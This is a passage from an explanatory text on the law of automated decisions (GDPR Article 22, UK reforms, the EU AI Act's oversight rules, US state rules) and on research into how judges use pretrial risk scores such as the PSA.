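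If Novak's agency were in an EU country and had no officer, Article 22 would clearly cover her refusal. A caseworker typed in code 30, but that wouldn't change the result, because software then made the decision. "Automated processing" includes fixed rules, so the article would cover an averaging scheme like Robodebt as well as a machine-learning model.

Losing a benefit is a legal effect. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 give the refusal of a social benefit as an example. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. An advertisement for shoes would normally not count. Delays are harder to classify. Britain's fraud model wrongly flags some people, who then wait an extra day, and the significance of that delay probably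 depends on how much food they have at home.

An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- It needs the decision in order to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Novak has no contract with the agency, and her consent would mean little if the alternative was to go without money. A benefits agency will therefore usually need a law that permits fully automated decisions. German social law lets an authority issue such a decision as long as nothing calls for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated procedure would not pick up. If Novak had claimed in Germany and mentioned the refused shift, she could argue that the agency broke this rule,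 even if its form had no place to record the shift.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, Article 22 requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for people to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. This requirement doesn't cover decisions based on national law, so people affected by them have to look for these safeguards in that law. This is an odd gap, because people on benefits are especially likely to be subject to such decisions.

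The law further restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. They may use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case. The obvious repair to Novak's form, adding a box for "family care" backed by a doctor's letter, would bring health data into the file and so tighten the legal conditions for automating the decision.

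In this part of Article 22, "human intervention" means reconsidering a decision on request. If a person actually makes the decision before it goes out, the article does not apply. Monitoring decisions as they go out is neither of these. If an officer watches 200 refusals an hour go out and stops three, the other 197 are still automated decisions, and the agency needs one of the three exceptions to make them.

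### The nominal human

An agency could try to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. If a click by the officer were enough to make every refusal a human decision, Article 22 would not apply, and the agency would need no exception. Novak would then be worse off than if no officer were involved, because she would lose the special rights that come with automation, including the right to be told about the logic behind the decision.

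Under the authorities' guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The involvement must be meaningful, which means that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data. Guidelines do not bind courts, though, and for several years it was unclear whether judges would check that a person who clicked to approve a decision had meaningfully reviewed it.

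In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in closing the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal, whom it accused of fraud. Uber said that software flagged suspicious trips and a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, which a lower court had accepted as sufficient in 2021. Nobody had heard the drivers' side before the accounts were closed, and Uber had not established what qualifications the reviewers had. In effect, the ruling requires the company to prove that its reviewers contribute to the decision, and a job title or a log of clicks is not enough proof.

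The agency with the officer would do badly. It could show that the officer had the power to refuse a recommendation, but it would have trouble showing that the officer had looked at anything that could have led to a refusal.

### SCHUFA and the score from outside

Arrangements are more awkward when the software and the person belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down a customer, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about OQ and to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual items and their weights secret. It added that it only passed on information and that the lenders made the decisions.

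The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court answered on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21. Its reasoning went through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about a person.
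2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, as nobody disputed.
3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court worried that, on SCHUFA's view, the lender would take the decision but could not explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to, since it had decided nothing. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody invokes it, although the text is worded as a right.

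The ruling did not ban credit scores, since SCHUFA could still rely on an exception. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to check whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid one. The ruling also leaves unclear who should intervene in practice. An employee of the credit agency can correct a wrong entry but cannot grant the loan, and the reverse is true of a bank employee.

"Draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold. How often an officer follows the score can be misleading evidence of how strongly the decision draws on it. Suppose the officer stops one of 200 recommended refusals. If the software was wrong about 20 of them, the officer missed at least 19 bad refusals. If it was wrong about only one, the officer may have caught the only error. The agreement rate is 99.5% in both cases. To find out whether the officer contributes anything, a court has to look at the files where the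 software was wrong, or at least ask how the officer could have noticed the errors.

### Later rulings

Later in December 2023, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning to advice within a single public body. The public employment service had planned to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Advisers could depart from the result, so their position was almost the same as the officer's. The court held that calculating the estimate could still be an automated decision if it in fact determined which group a person ended up in, and that the lower court had to find out how much the advisers relied on it in practice.

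In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people are entitled to know about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract at about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In case C-203/22, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the data had actually been used. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be. Novak's agency could easily do this by telling her that the doctor's letter would have changed the result, and she would then also know what to send.

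The largest penalty under Article 22 again concerned Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts when ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports.

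Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. The authority treated even temporary suspensions as covered by the rule, because drivers earn nothing through Uber while their accounts are blocked.

Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a post for a company that trains businesses in compliance, draws three practical tests from the case. A reviewer needs the authority to reach a different outcome, access to the reasons why this person was flagged, and the capacity to disagree, which includes time and training. The officer with 200 files has the authority but fails the other two tests, because the screen shows a score of four without the reasons for it, and 18 seconds a file is too little time. Hennis also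 points out that an organisation that buys the software from a supplier still has the duty, because the duty falls on whoever decides about the person. That is right for most purchases, though after SCHUFA a supplier whose scores its customers nearly always follow may have duties of its own.

### Britain changes the default

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which came into force on February 5, 2026.

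The old rule forbade solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new rule allows an organisation to make most such decisions, provided it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and gives people four safeguards. It must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

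In terms of the four roles, British law used to expect a person to be involved before the decision and now promises one afterwards. If Novak were in Britain, software alone could lawfully refuse her, and her protection would depend on her writing back. People who write back may be served as well as before. The change matters most for those who don't, either because they assume the letter is right or because they have no energy left to argue.

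The Act puts into statute what the EU's courts had to work out. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The government can add detail by regulation, so a minister could declare whether the officer's 18 seconds are enough.

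The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, not just apply it routinely. They should also consider other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The regulator also notes that a process can be solely automated even if a person typed in the data, so Novak's caseworker does not count as human intervention just for entering her data.

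### The EU's proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission also wants to change the EU rule. On November 19, 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One of the package's amendments would rewrite Article 22.

The proposal would have reworded the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a statement that a significant decision *may* rest solely on automated processing, but only in the same three situations. It would also have added that the contract exception applies "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

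The added phrase would have a larger effect than the new opening. At present, an organisation has to show that it needs the automated decision for the contract, and the authorities read this strictly. If a lender's staff could assess loan applications just as well, it is hard to argue that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could automate the assessment even if it had staff available to do it. Customers would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

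AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. This is a slight overstatement, since a rule that permits something only in three situations forbids it in all others. Still, turning a person's right into a company's permission may affect how courts decide doubtful cases. Neither change would matter much for Novak, because a benefits agency relies on legislation, not a contract.

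The EU's data protection authorities also resisted the package. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on February 10, 2026. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they had serious concerns about some of the changes to the GDPR. They objected especially to a narrower definition of personal data. This definition would also have affected automated decisions, because Article 22 does not protect people whose data no longer count as personal.

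The member states' first compromise text in the Council dropped the Commission's amendment to Article 22 altogether. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this and advised rejecting any reopening. By April the amendment was back in a different form. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the delegations, the presidency said that the new text preserved the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the present article. A business lobbying letter in the German parliament's register, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the result was practically the same as the current rule and failed to achieve the aim of making fully automated decisions easier.

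The letter is correct about the opening words but understates the importance of the change to the preamble. A May 27 draft from the Council of the EU (2026) restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions, keeps the three exceptions, and repeats the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. But its recital 38, which guides courts in interpreting the article, states that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. The lender with idle loan officers would therefore get most of what the Commission had offered, but through a recital rather than the article itself.

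The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Public discussion of the agreement has been about cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, and has barely mentioned Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* confirms that the definition of personal data stays as it is.

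The May draft may not be the Council's final position on automated decisions, since other parts of the package changed a good deal over the summer. In April the presidency wanted to delete a new article on using personal data for AI, arguing that it added nothing, but the October position includes such an article (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

The present Article 22 and the rulings on it still apply. Parliament has to settle its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and it is expected to do so in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the camps in Parliament still far apart.

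### Human oversight under the AI Act

Whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about individuals, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how developers build systems. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software for deciding on public benefits, credit and job applications.

The person in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

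- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

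A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The officer with 200 files could have all of this and still lack time to review each case properly. The screen could explain the score and warn about automation bias, and the officer could have taken a course and have a stop button. The Act sets no minimum time per case. A regulator might argue that an officer without time lacks "support", but the Act has no explicit rule to that effect. Whether people equipped in this way catch mistakes is an empirical question.

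Article 14 also doesn't entitle Novak to have a person decide her claim. It allows monitoring, in which refusals take effect without anyone reviewing each one. So an agency may comply with the AI Act and still break Article 22 if its software decides alone and no exception applies. An agency can also satisfy Article 22 by employing careful adjudicators while using software too badly designed to meet the AI Act's requirements.

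The two laws also cover different software. The AI Act leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not have been covered. Novak's checklist might or might not be covered, because its weights come from past claims.

The Act specifies a number of reviewers for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical features. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A second check can catch more false matches, but how many more depends on how often both people make the same mistake. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and they err independently, both will confirm only 1%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to be fooled by the same resemblance. If the second wrongly confirms half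 of the false matches that fooled the first, both will confirm 5%. Requiring them to verify the match separately helps a little, since it should at least prevent one from copying the other.

Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person check where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match can do the most damage in these areas.

The Act classifies AI systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". As a recital, this statement guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. It also does not specify how much of the thinking a judge may leave to the system, a question the Wisconsin Supreme Court faced in *State v. Loomis* over a risk score used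 at sentencing.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Council adopted a postponement on June 29 (Council of the EU, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2026), and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect in July. The duties will now apply to high-risk uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment from December 2, 2027, and to AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

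### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. The closest state counterpart is California's set of regulations under its consumer privacy law. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a significant decision about lending, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

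In California, a decision counts as human only if the person making it knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to decide, reviews that output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This standard is more exact than anything in Article 22, and the officer with 200 files doesn't meet it, because reading a score and a code in 18 seconds doesn't amount to reviewing the other relevant information. The consequences are milder than in Europe. A business whose reviewers fall short may keep using the technology, but it must tell people beforehand that it does so, explain on request how it reached a result, and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. There are further exceptions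 for some decisions about hiring and pay, and separate laws cover insurers' refusals of treatment.

The regulations cover businesses, not state agencies. If Novak lived in California, she could use them against a lender or an employer, but not against the unemployment office, where she would have to rely on her long-standing right to a hearing.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI in important decisions. It required care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and gave people an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review "if technically feasible". Businesses and the governor wanted changes, and the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. Before then, it replaced the statute with a narrower one that applies from January 1, 2027. The new law mainly gives people the right to be told about automated decisions, correct wrong data, and ask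 a person to reconsider an adverse result.

Both states therefore rely mainly on notifying people and reconsidering decisions on request, as Britain now does. Only the EU still bans solely automated decisions by default, and its exceptions are wide enough that many people there will also get human review only after they complain.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | Applies from |
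|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Consider all relevant data and change the decision | May 25, 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Reconsider the decision after hearing the person's objections | February 5, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand the system, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system | December 2, 2027, for listed uses; August 2, 2028, for regulated products |
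| AI Act, two-person rule (EU) | Remote identification from faces or other physical features | Verify the match separately from a second person | December 2, 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | A business replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | To count as human involvement: interpret the output, review other relevant information and change the decision | January 1, 2027 |
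| Colorado's replacement statute | An adverse result in an important decision that automated technology influenced | Reconsider the result on request | January 1, 2027 |

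## Risk scores and judges' decisions

A judge at an American bail hearing often has a risk score to consult and a few minutes to decide whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. Researchers can compare these decisions with what happened next much more easily than they can with benefit claims, because court records show who missed a hearing and whom the police arrested again.

### From nine factors to a recommendation

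Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid to develop the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain that the PSA was meant to work anywhere in the United States without interviews, which cost money and can cause legal trouble. It therefore uses only a person's age, current charge and court history. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, lists nine factors used to make three predictions.

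| Factor | Points for missing a hearing | Points for a new arrest | Points for a new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Earlier felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 | (counted above) |
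| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed hearing before that | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Court staff convert the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. The third total becomes a yes-or-no flag for violence, which is "yes" at four points or more.

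Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. This person has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year. The points are:

missing a hearing = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which gives a score of 4

new arrest = 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, which gives a score of 5

new violent arrest = 1 + 1 = 2, which gives no flag

A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice is between a signature bond and cash bail. People with a signature bond go home without paying. They owe a stated sum if they break the conditions, but the county rarely collects it. People with cash bail have to deposit the money before they are released, and those who can't may stay in jail until their case ends.

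Dane County's formula recommends cash bail if either score is 5 or 6, and also in some cases involving violence. It would therefore recommend cash bail for the 22-year-old. A year later, with the same history, this person would have five points toward the new-arrest score, which would be 4, and the formula would recommend a signature bond.

Some places give judges less detail. Kentucky uses a version of the PSA that reports only levels such as low, moderate or high, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

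### What a judge can see

Bail hearings in Dane County take place before court officers called commissioners. Greiner and colleagues sat in on several sessions. A commissioner can take account of a good deal that the nine factors omit:

- the police officer's sworn account of what happened
- the prosecutor's view of the incident, and whether the prosecutor wants cash bail
- the person's home, family and job, which the defence lawyer describes from a one-page form that an assistant tries to fill in at the jail that morning
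- the lawyers' answers to the commissioner's questions
- the person's appearance and manner, though they rarely speak

Most of this is useful information that the system lacks (U), and some is noise (ε). A hearing usually lasts three to seven minutes, and a commissioner may hold 20 to 40 of them in an afternoon.

PBS Wisconsin describes one of these hearings. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. In one, he was accused of punching his fiancée and taking her phone as she called 911. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the public defender asked for a second chance. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA. The score served as a tie-breaker after the commissioner had heard both sides.

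### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released person who was later arrested than to a randomly chosen released person who was not, with a tie counting as half. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools put about two in three such pairs in the right order.

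An AUC of 0.70 still leaves many errors. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, 250 of them are later arrested, and the scores of those who are arrested and those who are not follow bell curves of equal width. If the court labels the 250 people with the highest scores "high risk", about 110 of them will be arrested and 140, more than half, will not. About 140 of the people labelled "low risk" will also be arrested. The tool is still useful, because picking 250 people at random would have identified only about 62 of those later arrested.

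The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether about 10% of people rated at a 10% risk are arrested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that few studies check this. Accuracy can also vary by place and group. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a study of a South Dakota county, rated the PSA fair at predicting new arrests but poor at predicting missed hearings. The PSA worked better for white people than for Native Americans.

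All these figures take an arrest as the sign of an offence, with the problems described earlier for arrest as a proxy.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Ideally, researchers would compare judges with a tool by counting each side's mistakes, but some mistakes can't be seen. If a judge releases someone who is then arrested, the arrest is recorded, but if a judge keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because judges' own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

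Counting only visible mistakes, such as arrests after release, can make a harsh judge look good. A judge who releases ten very low-risk people out of 100 may see none of them arrested, even if 70 of the 90 detained would also have avoided arrest.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem. Suppose that a court uses a coin toss to divide 2,000 cases into two equal groups, and judges see the score in only one of them. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Say that this number, which nobody can observe, is 750. Without the score, judges release 570 of these 750 people, so they needlessly set bail for 180. With the score, they release 560 and needlessly set bail for 190. The score has led to ten more needless bail decisions. The researchers can work this out from the 570 and the 560, which they can observe, because the 750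 cancels out:

(750 − 560) − (750 − 570) = 570 − 560 = 10

The trial can show the difference in needless bail decisions between the two groups, but not how many there were in either. It also had no group in which the tool decided alone, so for comparisons with the tool alone, researchers can only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of bail hearings, the commissioner received a printout with the PSA scores and the recommendation, which staff withheld in the other half. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The table compares commissioners' decisions with the formula's recommendations, based on figures in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and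 colleagues.

| Commissioner's decision and PSA recommendation | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Commissioner signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Commissioner cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Total in agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

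Seeing the PSA raised commissioners' agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. They still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it, so the PSA mainly affected which people got cash bail.

These changes did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who was then arrested again, and cash bail for someone who would not have been. Neither kind became significantly more or less common when commissioners saw the PSA. Commissioners also did not get better at choosing when to override it.

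The formula alone would have produced more false positives, meaning needless cash bail. The difference was clear for non-white people but ambiguous for white people and for women. There was no significant difference in how often the formula would have released someone who was then arrested. Which system is better overall therefore depends on the relative weight given to the two mistakes, the ratio *r* from the discussion of cut-offs. For new arrests, the data favour the commissioners if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. Below that ratio the result is unclear, and the data do not favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

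The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the same inputs as the PSA and asked for a decision with reasons. It was harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed more needless cash bail in every group. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and newer models are far more capable. It also was not given the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, and a prompt that put more weight on the harm of jail might have made it more lenient.

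The published article still uses interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the final results for the whole trial, including what happened to people afterwards. Commissioners again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested for a new offence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

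Danser and colleagues' best guesses at explanations are that the PSA was poor at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people in Dane County, and that the choice of bail made little difference to behaviour. People with high scores missed hearings only a little more often than those with low scores. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way with either. Even a perfect score could therefore have prevented little crime by changing who got cash bail, though it could still have spared people needless bail and time in jail.

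The county ended the randomization before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that from January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible person in custody.

Elsewhere, courts have released more people after introducing the PSA. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that this happened in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, without a rise in missed hearings or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time and had already used a different risk tool, so the study cannot show how much the PSA itself contributed.

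### When judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on a tool's recommendations when they override them. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's own tool scored people from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

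Judges can override a tool because they think it ranks people wrongly or because they want to release more or fewer people overall. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed a hearing or been arrested, and compared that with how many of the people the judge released had done so.

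Some of those low scorers were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. If a judge had released everyone below a certain score, that judge's cases would have shown how the whole group behaved. Where no judge had done so, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released people who got into trouble, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

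An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Among the people judges released, 15.9% missed a hearing or were arrested. The estimated rate if judges had released everybody is 14.7%, which implies that the people in jail would, on average, have been less likely to miss a hearing or be arrested than those who were released.

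The estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the tool has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true share who do better could be close to zero or above 20%. The estimate also relies on the extended lines and the near-random rota. Without them, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. Still, the results were similar when the researchers drew the lines differently, looked only at missed hearings or only at new arrests, or weighted offences by their cost to society. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same split.

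The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones, and for people with similar records. The two groups differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. Experience, gender and political party did not predict who did well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

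### How both results can hold

In Dane County, following the formula alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the tool. The studies made different comparisons, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

Dane County's formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while commissioners imposed it on 25%. A harsher decision-maker will usually make more false positives, even if it ranks people just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed. Doing the same in Dane County would mean raising the formula's cut-off until it recommended cash bail for only 25% of people. That would remove about 200 of its 679 recommendations for cash bail, probably including many of its false positives. The trial is therefore a fair test of the recommendations the county used,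 but a poor test of whether the scores rank people better than commissioners do.

The hearings also differed. Dane County's commissioners had two lawyers and the defendant in the room. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted under five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little, so these judges had less of the useful information that justifies having a person decide. The city's tool also predicted well, while the PSA apparently did not in Dane County.

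The trial measured what a score adds to a judge's decision, while Angelova and colleagues measured what a judge's discretion adds to a score. Either can add little or nothing, because judges can disregard good advice and gain nothing from poor advice. An average can also hide differences between judges, and the trial did not rank individual commissioners.

### Other evidence on how people use scores

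A recommendation can affect judges even if it gives them no new information. In Kentucky, judges received a recommendation of lenient bail for some defendants but not for others with almost the same risk. Alex Albright used this difference in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased the number of lenient decisions by roughly 30% to 40%, for example from 50 in 100 cases to between 65 and 70.

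Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can say they followed the official advice if a person they release commits a violent crime. The study's design isolates the effect of the recommendation well, but it covers only cases near the line and can't reveal judges' motives. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

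Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which had introduced a risk score partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) found that people with high scores got longer sentences than before and people with low scores got shorter ones, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably. Judges often departed from the score for young defendants, who tend to have a high risk of reoffending but whom many judges consider less to blame. If judges had always followed the score, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

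These departures should not count as mistakes. Angelova and colleagues point out that a bail judge in the city they studied may consider only the risk before trial, while a sentencing judge may pursue several aims at once. Stevenson and Doleac's design shows how sentences changed after the state adopted the score, but it cannot show whether leniency towards the young was right.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested risk scores on online workers rather than judges. Participants read short descriptions of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a hearing or be arrested. Some also saw a risk score. Seeing the score improved their predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. Participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's. When the score was higher than they would have estimated without it, it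 influenced their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones.

In the laboratory, everyone saw the same facts and the researchers knew what had happened to each defendant, so they could cleanly test how people combine a score with a written description. But the participants were not judges, heard no lawyers and could not send anyone to jail, so these effects may be quite different in size in a courtroom.

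### *Loomis* and later rules

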